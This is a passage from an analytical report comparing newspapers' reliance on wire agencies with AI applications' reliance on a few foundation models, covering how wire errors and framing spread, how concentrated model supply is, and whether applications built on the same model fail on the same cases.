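That separation has largely ended, because the networks now share the AP count that served as a check on their common source in 2000. According to TheWrap's *Top News Networks Shift to AP Data for 2026, 2028 Elections* (2025), ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN agreed to join Fox in using AP's vote count, although each network's decision desk would still make its own calls. The five networks and AP also began to share a voter survey, which SSRS (2025), the polling firm that runs it, described as "a single source of election night polling". Other suppliers still exist, and FOX 35 Orlando's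 *How some US news organizations will make midterm race calls* (2026) reported just before the November 2026 elections that news organisations would use different data sources and methods.

### A press release with an agency's name on it

Election desks at least employ analysts to question the data. Editors who handle everyday agency copy often have neither the time nor the inclination.

In September 2009 an Australian television programme, *Hungry Beast*, invented a research body called the Levitt Institute and issued a press release about a survey of how gullible Australians were. *The Silent Partner* (Johnston and Forde, 2011) traces how the story spread. The national agency, Australian Associated Press (AAP), distributed it. Newspaper websites across the country ran it almost unchanged, and the national broadcaster's radio service and 32 other radio stations followed it up. The institute's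 headquarters was a derelict house, and its director's name was an alias from the sitcom *Seinfeld*. A sceptical audience member, not an editor, alerted the programme that exposed the hoax.

The outlets seem to have checked the story less carefully because it came from AAP. A former online journalist at *The Age*, one of the newspapers that ran it, told Johnston and Forde that reprinting a press release unchecked was a sackable offence there, but doing the same with AAP copy was normal practice. When the Australian Press Council criticised another AAP story, about a dubious survey of diamond buyers, the *Sydney Morning Herald* replied that it generally trusted wire services to follow proper procedures and did not have the resources to check everything they sent. That division of work is reasonable if the agency does its checks, but AAP's editor said that the agency received hundreds of reports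 a week and that the one behind the first story had deceived a busy reporter.

Sometimes an outlet could have caught the error by reading the whole story it was printing. In 2010 AAP reported that Australians would rather give up sex, their cars and their friends than go without alcohol for a month. But further down, the same story reported that one in five drinkers would rather give up sex, 12% their friends and 12% their car. Newspapers in Australia, Britain and India still ran the exaggerated version in their headlines. The foreign news sites that Johnston and Forde found did not credit AAP, and Britain's *Daily Star* credited its own reporter.

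A false report can also do damage before anyone corrects it. Clark's *Faking it* describes a later press release in which an anti-mining campaigner posed as the bank ANZ and announced that it had withdrawn funding from a coal mine. AAP was among several outlets that published the claim, and panicked investors briefly cut the mining company's value by more than $300 million. Other outlets also received the release, so the agency was not solely responsible for its spread.

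### When the agency corrects itself

In July 2017 AP reported that the Ukrainian journalist Volodymyr Volovodyuk had been beaten to death. He had survived the attack, and AP issued a correction six days later. The following March, the original story was still on the websites of *The Seattle Times*, ABC News, Fox News and several other outlets, according to Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute.

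Poynter then examined all 149 corrections that AP issued between 20 January and 19 February 2018. For more than half of them, an uncorrected version of the story was still available on other websites.

The cause was mostly technical. Subscribers copy an agency's story into their own publishing software, where they can edit it, but the copy isn't linked to the original. When AP corrects its own version, someone at each outlet has to see the correction and apply it by hand. AP's head of standards told Poynter that news organisations were responsible for passing corrections on to their readers. If outlets embedded the story instead, as they can with a video, corrections would appear on every site at once, but so would new mistakes, and outlets could no longer adapt the story. Applications that call a model on its provider's servers face a similar trade-off.

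"More than half" is a share of stories, and a story would count even if only one of a hundred outlets missed the correction. The figure therefore shows that errors commonly survived somewhere, but not what proportion of outlets failed to fix them. It also leaves out mistakes that editors removed before publication and mistakes that AP never noticed.

The other cases have a similar limitation, since people investigated them because something had gone wrong. An editor who quietly deletes a doubtful sentence from an agency report gives no one a reason to investigate. To measure how often outlets catch errors, a researcher would need to sample agency mistakes and follow each to every client, including those that changed or dropped it. It is unclear whether anyone has done this systematically. Forde and Johnston's *The news triumvirate* developed a method for following press releases through AAP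 and into the news, but the method doesn't track mistakes.

These cases also don't show that outlets would make fewer mistakes without a shared source. AP was publishing about 2,000 stories a day, so 149 corrections in a month is roughly one for every 400 stories. According to Edelman, VNS's models had helped call about 2,000 races before the 2000 election, with only six errors. Konner acknowledges that the pool could also afford larger polls than a single network could, which reduces some kinds of error. If a hundred small newsrooms each covered the same foreign war or counted the same votes, they might well make more mistakes in total than one agency does, though fewer readers would see each mistake.

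## Did the wire also shape what outlets stressed and how they told it?

A newspaper may copy a news agency's choice of subjects and words, so the agency can influence it even when its reports contain no mistakes. American editors tended to print the wire's mix of topics, and in one well-measured case a change in an agency's vocabulary spread to its clients. It is much less clear whether outlets adopted the wire's deeper framing, such as who is to blame for a strike. Wire copy also displaced a good deal of openly partisan reporting, so its influence was not simply harmful.

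### The editor who kept his rejects

For a week in February 1949, the wire editor of a Midwestern morning newspaper saved all the agency copy he rejected and wrote his reasons on it each night. White (1964), in *The "Gatekeeper"*, a reprint of the 1950 study, calls him Mr. Gates. Three agencies sent him about 12,000 column inches that week, and he used 1,297.

Mr. Gates's reasons were often personal. He marked 18 items "B.S." and 16 "Propaganda", and rejected one because "he's too Red". All three agencies sent a statement in which an American cardinal complained that news agencies weren't giving their sources in reports on the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary, and Mr. Gates rejected it three times. White concluded that news selection was highly subjective.

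But the mix of topics he printed was much less idiosyncratic. Labour news made up 5.5% of both the copy he received and the copy he used, and disasters made up 3.4% of both. National politics made up 14.5% of what he received and 15.8% of what he used. The main exception was human interest, which made up 35% of what he received and 23% of what he used. He told White that he tried for variety but kept no rigid balance, since the wire reports "can't keep a strictly balanced diet".

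Later researchers thought this resemblance more remarkable than his prejudices. Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, review several studies that found the same resemblance elsewhere. In the most striking, *News Selection Patterns Among Iowa Dailies* (1965), Gold and Simmons studied 24 newspapers that got all their state, national and international news from one AP circuit. They ranked 13 topics by their share of the wire and by their share of each paper's coverage. The coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.915. This means the average correlation between pairs of rankings was about 0.91.

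Guido Stempel's study of 21 metropolitan newspapers, also in Whitney and Becker's review, shows how such a match can arise. The papers used 22% of the stories that AP's afternoon wire sent from Washington, 20% of those from the rest of the country and 24% of those from abroad. When each kind of story has about the same chance of getting into the paper, the paper's mix of stories ends up close to the wire's.

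### Influence or shared taste?

Gold and Simmons saw two possible explanations. Newspapers might have accepted the wire's emphasis uncritically, or wire and newspaper editors might have agreed about what counts as news. If they agreed, the newspapers would have printed much the same mix without the wire, just as unrelated AI models can fail together on hard questions.

Whitney and Becker varied the mix of topics to separate the two. In May 1979 they gave 46 newspaper and television editors in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio, two files of 98 cards, each card with the opening paragraph of a supposed wire story. One file had roughly the usual mix, from 5 labour stories to 24 international ones. The other had 14 stories on each of seven topics. Five journalism teachers and staff had rated the stories beforehand, so that each topic's stories were about equally newsworthy in both files. Each editor chose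 21 stories from each file, and about half the editors started with the file that had equal numbers.

If editors shared the wire's taste, they should have rebuilt something like the usual mix from the equal file, with plenty of international and political news and little about labour. They did not:

| Topic | Usual file: share of stories | Usual file: share of choices | Equal file: share of choices |
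|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 5.1% | 5.3% | 11.0% |
| Accidents and disasters | 7.1% | 7.3% | 20.7% |
| Crime and vice | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.0% |
| Human interest | 14.3% | 17.9% | 11.7% |
| National | 16.3% | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| Political | 21.4% | 21.7% | 9.7% |
| International | 24.5% | 13.4% | 8.7% |

In the usual file, the correlation between what the editors received and what they chose was 0.71. In the equal file, the correlation between their choices and the usual proportions was −0.41, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The editors also agreed more when the mix was familiar. At least half of them chose each of 24 stories in the usual file, but just 7 in the equal file. Newspaper and television editors chose almost the same mix from the usual file, but favoured different topics in the equal one.

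Whitney and Becker conclude that local editors accept the proportions the wire normally sends but don't routinely share its news values. They had also considered that editors might take a familiar mix of stories as a guide to what matters and fall back on their own preferences when the mix looks odd. The results fit that explanation best, because editors chose unevenly even from the file that had equal numbers of stories in each category.

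The statistics are weak, however, because each correlation rests on only seven topics, even though there were 46 editors. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from about −0.1 to 0.95, and the published p-value of 0.037 matches a one-sided test. The interval around −0.41 reaches up to about 0.5, so the editors could still have moderately shared the wire's taste. Leaving out just one topic, international news, also raises the 0.71 correlation to 0.97.

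The 0.71 also can't show that editors took the proportions as a cue, because picking 21 cards at random would, on average, reproduce the mix in the file too. Editors may have chosen more political stories because there were more good ones to choose from. This makes little difference to readers, since either way the newspaper's mix depends on the wire's. The result for the equal file is more informative because it could easily have supported the shared-taste explanation but didn't.

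### Same mix, different stories

Stempel looked at which stories editors used and drew a more reassuring conclusion. In an earlier study of six small Michigan dailies, which Whitney and Becker also describe, only 8 of 764 wire stories appeared in all six papers. In 1985 Stempel compared nine national and large regional outlets, three of them television networks. According to Carlson's summary in *Reviews*, their mix of topics was largely the same, but they differed substantially in which stories they ran. Stempel thought worries about standardised news were overstated and that common news judgement might explain the similar mix.

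This is better evidence for shared taste among editors than the Iowa study could provide. The *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the networks had their own reporters, so they could have departed from the wire's mix of stories far more easily than a small Iowa daily. The two findings are compatible, because editors with no other source of foreign news may follow the wire while those with their own reporters use their own judgement and choose a similar mix.

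When editors select different stories from the same wire, they limit how far one wrong report spreads, but they can't make up for what the agency leaves out. If the agency has no reporter in a country, none of their papers will carry news from there, however much their selections differ.

### When the wire replaced partisan reporting

The best evidence in the wire's favour comes from nineteenth-century Wisconsin. In *News Bias and the Telegraph*, Shaw (1967) examined 1,097 stories about presidential campaigns in the state's English-language dailies between 1852 and 1916. Shaw counted a story as biased if its value statements left a present-day reader with a positive or negative feeling about a candidate. Between the 1880 and 1884 elections, the share of campaign stories that came by wire rose from 47.4% to 88.5%, and the biased share fell from 42.1% to 3.3%.

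Shaw's account of why papers used more wire copy makes it more plausible that the wire caused the change, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Western Union's network grew from about 234,000 miles of wire in 1880 to 431,000 in 1884. Telegraph rates and the price of newsprint were falling, and the press associations were expanding. These reasons mostly concern cost and supply, so editors could have turned to the wire without having already decided to be impartial.

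Still, the switch to wire copy accounts for only part of the decline. Before 1884, 23.2% of wire stories and 53.0% of other stories were biased. From 1884 onwards, the figures were 1.4% and 34.7%. If only the proportions of wire and other stories had changed, the overall share of biased stories would have fallen from about 48% to 28%, but it fell to about 7%. The rest of the decline came from both kinds of story becoming less partisan. Shaw suggests that local reporters may have learned to imitate the wire's style, which would be another form of influence, but did not test this. A general move away from party journalism would produce the same pattern.

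Shaw's measure is also limited because it recorded whether newspapers had added bias to wire copy, for instance by inserting a hostile opening paragraph, and did not test the copy itself. Shaw did observe that almost all the wire stories that papers ran unaltered would have counted as unbiased. But checking each story for praise and blame can't detect a preference in the choice of stories. A story can avoid every value statement and still follow one candidate's speeches more closely than another's, or treat tariffs as the only issue in the election.

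An agency that sells to both Democratic and Republican papers has good reason to avoid offending either, but less reason to avoid assumptions that both parties share. The wire could therefore have replaced many local biases with one weaker bias common to all its clients.

Suppose a hundred newspapers each lean towards one party or the other, independently, by a typical 10 points on some scale, and that the leanings have no overall direction. The average across all hundred will typically be off by only 10/√100 = 1 point, because most of the leanings cancel out. Now suppose they all switch to a wire story that leans 2 points towards one party. Readers in each town get a paper that is five times closer to neutral, but the national average is now off by 2 points instead of about 1. Readers can no longer discover the lean by comparing two newspapers, either. (Real party papers need not have balanced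 so neatly, in which case the wire could have improved the average too.)

Whether this left readers better off overall depends on what they had read before. The wire was probably an improvement for someone whose town had one fiercely partisan paper. People who used to read two opposing papers may have lost more, because disagreements between the papers would have shown which claims were in dispute.

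### One phrase disappears

An agency's influence is hard to separate from everything else that affects the news, unless the agency suddenly changes something. AP did so in April 2013, when it banned the phrase "illegal immigrant" from its copy. Columbia Journalism Review's *No clear consensus yet* (2014) reports that the new rule allowed "illegal" to describe an action but not a person, except in essential direct quotations.

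*Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2023) compared outlets that had relied heavily on AP before the ban with outlets that had not. If the phrase was going out of fashion, its use should have declined in both groups, so a larger decline in the AP-reliant group would suggest that AP's copy made a difference. An earlier version of the study, *Media persuasion through slanted language*, found that use of the phrase fell 28% in AP-reliant outlets relative to the others.

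The American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023) reports that the volume, sentiment and political slant of AP's immigration coverage stayed about the same, which makes the comparison cleaner. AP mostly dropped direct references to people's legal status instead of substituting another label. The phrase declined more in left-leaning outlets.

AP's copy can't explain the whole national decline. In the average outlet, according to Djourelova's *Online Appendix*, the phrase appeared in about 25% of articles that mentioned immigrants before the ban and about 14% afterwards. But only about 2% of articles mentioning immigrants came detectably from AP, so even if all of AP's reports had used the phrase before the ban and none had afterwards, they would account for only about 2 of those 11 points. Most of the change must have happened in articles that outlets wrote themselves.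 Some outlets may have adopted AP's stylebook, which many American newsrooms use as a guide, and others may have been responding to the same campaign by immigrants' advocates that preceded AP's decision.

The change seems to have slightly affected readers' views. After the ban, support for more border security fell by 0.8 percentage points for each additional standard deviation of reliance on AP by a county's newspapers, which is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Reliance on Reuters, which changed its language only in 2014 and less abruptly, showed no such pattern, and neither did opinions on unrelated issues such as healthcare. One agency's editorial decision therefore had a small but measurable effect on opinion in many places at once, without any factual error that an editor could have caught.

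### From words to frames

Counting a banned phrase is easier than comparing frames, which requires someone to read both the agency's report and the resulting article and judge what each presents as the cause or the point of the story. Researchers seem to have compared frames far less often than they have matched topics or text.

The survey about Australians and alcohol that Johnston and Forde traced comes close to showing that the wire shaped what outlets stressed. In its press release, the charity behind the survey described what "many Australians" would give up sooner than alcohol. The Australian agency AAP dropped the "many", which made a minority's answer sound true of Australians in general. Britain's *Daily Star* then changed the wording and added a comment from an Australian in London, but it kept AAP's angle. A newspaper can therefore rewrite an agency's sentences and still accept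 its interpretation of the story.

One light-hearted story can't show how often frames survive rewriting. A stronger study would sample agency reports at random, code the frame in each report and in the articles based on it, and compare these frames with those in coverage of the same events by reporters who hadn't used the agency. Without that comparison, matching frames could again be due only to shared taste.

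### Slant without copying

Outlets can also become similar without sharing a supplier. Breed (1955) described influence running "down" from larger newspapers to smaller ones, as if the small paper's editor had employed the big paper's editors to help lay out the page. A study of cable television suggests that influence can also work less directly, through the audience.

In *Media Slant is Contagious*, Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2022) asked whether Fox News, a conservative cable channel, changed the language of local newspapers. They trained a model on speeches in Congress to recognise two-word phrases that Republicans or Democrats favoured, then used it to score 15.1 million article openings from 718 newspapers between 2005 and 2008. They measured a newspaper's slant as the share of its articles that sounded more Republican than Democratic.

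Conservative areas probably have both more Fox viewers and more conservative newspapers, so comparing places by how much Fox people watch would be misleading. Widmer and colleagues instead used Fox's channel number on local cable systems. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, and cable companies had assigned the numbers largely for historical reasons. Where Fox's number was 11 places lower, households watched about 23 more minutes of it a month.

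An increase of one standard deviation in Fox viewing moved local newspapers towards Republican language by about half a standard deviation, or roughly a tenth of the difference between Republican and Democratic speeches in Congress. The estimate may be high for a typical newspaper. Widmer and colleagues calculate that earlier research implies an effect about half as large, and they note that their method captures the newspapers that responded to differences in channel position, and these newspapers may be unusually responsive.

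Copying is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the shift also appeared in stories about local schools, hospitals and government offices, which Fox did not cover. The effect was not detectable between 1997 and 2004, although Fox was already on the air. It emerged as the channel's influence on voting grew, and newspapers shifted most in the counties where voters shifted most. Widmer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Fox persuaded readers and the newspapers then adapted to them, though they can't rule out that it also persuaded journalists or owners.

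Fox broadcasts directly to the public, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size for news agencies. But it shows that a newspaper can take on a national outlet's slant even in local stories it writes entirely itself. Software that searches for copied text would miss this.

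## How many AI applications depend on how few models?

No one seems to have counted how many AI applications depend on each foundation model. A handful of providers and model families seem to account for most use, but each available figure covers only some of the ways to access a model. Researchers could measure newspapers' dependence on news agencies by comparing their text with agency copy. This is harder with AI because most answers are private and one model can word the same answer in many ways, so researchers have had to rely on sales, downloads and the labels that developers attach to their models.

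### Several routes to one model

The simplest way for an application to use a provider's model is to call it over the internet. The application sends text to the provider's servers, and the developer pays by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. The application can also reach the same model through a cloud host. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models both directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025). Developers can instead use an aggregator. The leading one, OpenRouter, gives them a single connection to hundreds of models and forwards each request to a company that hosts the chosen model.

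Some providers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, fine-tune it or rent it from a hosting company. Distillation trains a new model on an older one's outputs. The new model has its own weights, so it needs no connection to the original provider and keeps working if the old model disappears.

One application can use several of these routes at once. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers doctors' questions by calling a model, M, on the model provider's servers. The assistant transcribes consultations with a vendor's software, which rents M through Amazon's cloud. Its backup is an account with an aggregator, which finds M on Microsoft's cloud. A small model on the hospital's own computers, trained by its developer on M's answers, sorts the incoming questions. The hospital deals with four suppliers but depends on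 one original model. If the provider's servers go down, the other three routes may keep working. But if M gives the wrong dose for a drug, the backup will probably give it too, and the small model may have picked up some of M's other faults.

Having more suppliers doesn't necessarily mean having a wider variety of models. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies hosting models in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, but most of the newcomers served open models that other companies had trained, and more than 20 hosts offered some of the same models.

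### Which models get the most use

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes an estimate from an investor's report that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88% of the market for models that businesses call over the internet. Researchers have better-documented data from OpenRouter, but *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens.

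Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked OpenRouter sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. In the median week, the ten largest versions took 88% of revenue. A typical frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer versions from rival companies. Many applications therefore rely on the same few models at any given time, but those models change within months.

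OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they chose a service that makes switching between models easy. Its data leave out providers' own consumer products and large companies with negotiated contracts. Seven in ten OpenRouter accounts use models from at least two providers, according to Borri and colleagues. Demirer and colleagues, who also had company-level records from Microsoft's cloud, found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. Most of the others still put over 90% of their use on one model, which looks more like testing alternatives than relying on them. Microsoft's records may miss models that a firm bought elsewhere, but they suggest that many more firms have a second model available than use one regularly.

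Market shares also depend on what is counted. Google disclosed in 2026 that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. Borri and colleagues put the world total at roughly 5 to 7 quadrillion, which would make Google's share about half or more. But Google's figure covers all its products, and a token used for a trivial task counts as much as one used for a diagnosis. Usage can also be measured in people, and Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million used leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Many of them use a provider's own assistant rather than a separate application, but the total doesn't show how many use more than one system.

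For downloadable models, the best evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen family was the parent of 69% of new derivatives (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted models) in February 2026, and Meta's Llama was the parent of 11%. These percentages cover only derivatives that had more than five downloads and a tag naming one of about 1,500 tracked models as their parent. They leave out models that companies fine-tune privately, and they count every derivative equally, regardless of how many people use it.

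Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Automated software may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. In February 2026, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as those of the next eight major developers combined, largely because of Qwen's small models. But on OpenRouter, where customers pay for use, DeepSeek led among open models.

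Some people run downloaded models on servers that anyone can reach over the internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) found such servers, running a popular program called Ollama, on 4,465 networks, and no network accounted for much more than 8% of observations. An outage on one network would therefore affect few of the servers. But these figures don't show how many different models the servers run, and all of them could be running copies of Qwen.

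There is no comparable figure for distillation, and some distilled models derive from two model families. For example, DeepSeek made its R1-Distill-Qwen models by training Qwen models on answers generated by R1, so a count that assigned each model to one family would miss either Qwen or R1.

### Counting vendors or original models

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

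HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1 if one supplier has the whole market and close to 0 if thousands of small suppliers share it. Regulators usually multiply the index by 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated, as *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) explains.

Suppose ten vendors each supply a tenth of the AI assistants used in a country's hospitals. Five of them build on model A, three on model B and two on model C. Model C then turns out to be a fine-tuned copy of A.

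| Grouped by | Shares | HHI | HHI × 10,000 | 1 / HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Ten of 10% | 0.10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Model the vendor names | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 3,800 | 2.6 |
| Original model | 70%, 30% | 0.58 | 5,800 | 1.7 |

The same ten products look like a competitive market in the first row and close to a monopoly in the last. The final column gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index. It would also equal the effective number of independent systems if all vendors had the same error rate, assistants with the same original model always failed together, and those with different original models failed independently, but real assistants will not meet these conditions exactly.

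On Hugging Face, many downloads come from accounts that repackage other developers' models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) lists the accounts with the most downloads of recent models of all kinds, including image generators, in the year to August 2025. The top account was lmstudio-community, with 16.4%, which mainly converts other developers' models into formats that run more efficiently. Three such repackagers together had over 22% of downloads, while DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%. Grouping downloads by account would make lmstudio-community appear to be the leading developer, so for some analyses Longpre and colleagues credited each download to the developer of the base model.

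Grouping models by family can also overstate how many would fail together. The Qwen family's Qwen3 series alone includes 66 models. A mistake in training data they all share could affect every one of them, while a fault introduced by one update might affect only a single version. Zhang and colleagues count each version separately, which suits faults confined to one version but could understate the effect of faults that many versions share.

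### Hidden dependence

Grouping applications by original model requires knowing which model each one uses. No one seems to have systematically counted how often developers disclose this. OpenRouter ranks the applications that use each model, but it includes only those whose developers agree to be listed, and it gives those developers a 1% discount. Other developers may not disclose their model, like the newspapers that printed agency copy without a credit.

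Disclosure laws mostly don't cover which model an application runs on. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, with an exemption for many open models. Article 50 requires applications to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Neither article requires an application to name its model to users. Bengio and colleagues note that California's SB 53 also requires some information-sharing about AI risks, but it is aimed at developers of frontier models.

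Providers don't voluntarily fill the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models and found them especially secretive about training data, computing power and how people use the models after release. The average score was 40 out of 100, a marked fall from the year before (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025). Companies that publish their models' weights scored higher on average, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which make some of the models that other developers adapt most, were in the bottom half (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

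Sometimes even an application's developer can't be sure which model the application uses. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers that claim to offer GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Of the 13 services in its table, only one had an identifiable legal entity, and the other 12 took payment through an individual. A vendor that bought from one of these resellers could unknowingly name the wrong model.

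A company may know which model it uses but not who else depends on that model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which discusses British finance, argues that individual firms cannot see a dependence they share with the rest of their sector. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified concentration among suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk.

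The easiest way to work out a model's ancestry is to read its label. Hugging Face uses a tag that links a fine-tuned model to its parent, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes. However, labels are often missing, so Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record the origins and other features of 2,875 of the most downloaded models.

If a model's weights are public, a researcher can compare them with those of a suspected parent. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so two large models with nearly identical weights almost certainly have a common origin. This test fails for a distilled model that was trained from scratch, and nobody outside the developer can run it on a closed model. In those cases, a researcher can only ask both models the same unusual questions and look for shared quirks. Shared quirks are weaker evidence because both models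 may have learned them from the same web pages.

### What the International AI Safety Report measured

Bengio and colleagues state that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications that affect billions of users in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. Like Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, they warn that one model's faults can spread to the applications built on it, and they add that this could harm several sectors at once. They also say that models from different developers may share weaknesses, because separately trained systems seem to process information in similar ways.

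It is plausible that most applications rely on a few models, but the passage doesn't give the number of applications per model. It cites a Partnership on AI paper about documenting the impacts of foundation models to support its claim about their reach. The chart beside it shows that 64.5% of notable models released in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Where models were developed is little evidence of how widely they are used, since a country could produce many notable models that few people adopt.

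For the claim that faults spread, Bengio and colleagues cite a philosophical article, Kleinberg and Raghavan's mathematical model, and *Picking on the Same Person*, which does include experiments. The claim about similar processing draws on research that compares models' internal representations, but similar representations don't by themselves show that two models fail on the same cases.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI. The 2026 edition says part of the difficulty is that developers, regulators and policymakers struggle to find out which applications a given model supports. Its account is therefore better read as a well-argued warning than as a measurement of how much depends on each model.

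### Is concentration rising or falling?

Concentration seems to have fallen among companies that sell access to models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the concentration index at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized suppliers to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over the same period. The paper calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated based on older American thresholds, but the market is still highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines. The paper's market shares also differ from those on OpenRouter, where Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025, so the exact values are less reliable than the downward trend.

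Open models have become more concentrated again, at least by downloads and derivatives. Longpre and colleagues found that the concentration of Hugging Face downloads fell substantially until 2024 and began to rise again in 2025. Qwen's share of new derivatives grew from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. That share alone adds about 4,760 (0.69² × 10,000) to a concentration index of new derivatives by model family, more than the whole index for paid access in early 2023.

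Actual use of open models has instead become less concentrated, at least on OpenRouter. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models handled over half of the open-model tokens there, but a year later no model had more than 25%, according to *State of AI* (2026). Developers may be fine-tuning one family of small models while sending their everyday requests to a wider range of large ones.

These trends may not last. *Concentrating Intelligence* argues that economies of scale and scope could push the market towards greater concentration, because a company can spread the cost of computing power, data and skilled staff over more customers and products.

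These figures don't show whether the average application now has more or fewer alternatives to its main model than it did in 2023. To find out, researchers would need a random sample of applications, weighted by how many people or decisions they affect. They would have to trace each component through its vendor and host to the original model and version, and repeat this at least yearly because versions lose share quickly. Providers could identify their direct customers, but cloud hosts, aggregators and vendors would have to supply much of the remaining data. Only tests of the models could reveal undeclared distillation.

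## Do applications built on the same model fail the same people and cases?

Applications built on the same model often fail on the same cases, but not always, because a model writes a new answer to each prompt. Three hospital assistants built on the same model could describe the same drug differently, and one could get the dose wrong while the other two got it right. Experiments show fairly clearly that systems trained on the same data tend to fail the same people. Results for shared foundation models are more mixed, and the best data on real decisions come from a hiring vendor whose software did not use a language model.

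### What can break the link

Answers from the same model differ partly by chance, because a language model works out a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This makes applications unlikely to share the model's occasional mistakes, but does little to stop them sharing mistakes it makes consistently. If all three hospitals ask about the same dose and the model has a 5% chance of getting it wrong each time, all three answers will be wrong once in 8,000 times. But if the model has learned the wrong dose and gives it 90% of the time, all three will be wrong 73% of the time.

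Rewording a prompt seems to change the answers only slightly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 models on 30 prompts and four paraphrases of each. The average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to different wordings. These figures don't show whether the answers were wrong, and two hospitals' system prompts may differ by much more than a paraphrase. Instructions that change how a model works through a task can have a larger effect. In a test on homelessness and poverty, *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found that prompting models to reason step by step made their choice of keywords more varied.

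Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can remove a shared error or add one that no other application has. But related models can keep making the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama model for images and text and a related text-only model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that the original training data limits later efforts to restore variety.

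Retrieval can make up for missing or outdated knowledge. An assistant that retrieves the right dosing table doesn't need to rely on what the model learned in training. It can still misread the table, though, and if all three hospitals retrieve the same faulty guideline, they share a second source of error. The errors most likely to survive every layer are therefore consistent ones that don't depend on a missing fact, such as misreading certain kinds of sentences or undervaluing certain kinds of job applicants.

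### A better ranking can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when two firms hire from the same candidates, a more accurate shared algorithm can lower the quality of their decisions.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one employee from three candidates, who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with software that gives every user the same ranking. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, a ranking is less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If that factor is 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the software, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the software does so 60% of the time.

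| What the firms use | Average value of a firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 62.1 each |
| One uses the software | 64.1 with the software, 61.4 with the recruiter |
| Both use the software | 61.9 each |

Each firm hires better employees with the software, whether its competitor goes without it (64.1 instead of 62.1) or uses it (61.9 instead of 61.4). So both adopt it and end up with slightly worse employees than if neither had.

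This happens because the firms no longer correct each other's mistakes. The software ranks the best candidate last 12.4% of the time, and then neither firm hires that person. A single recruiter ranks the best candidate last more often, 14.3% of the time, but two independent recruiters rarely both do so, and the best candidate goes unhired only 11.6% of the time.

The general theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice on either must be better, on average, than the second choice on the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy, some more accurate algorithm leads both firms into this trap. The Mallows model always meets the conditions, but other models may not. Under the Plackett–Luce model,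 sharing a ranking has no effect. Under another model, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

The loss is usually small, about 0.2% in the example above and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's, and it disappears if the software is much better than the recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly when firms use the shared ranking strategically instead of just following it. So the theorem is evidence that a more accurate shared system can make things worse, but weaker evidence that it usually will.

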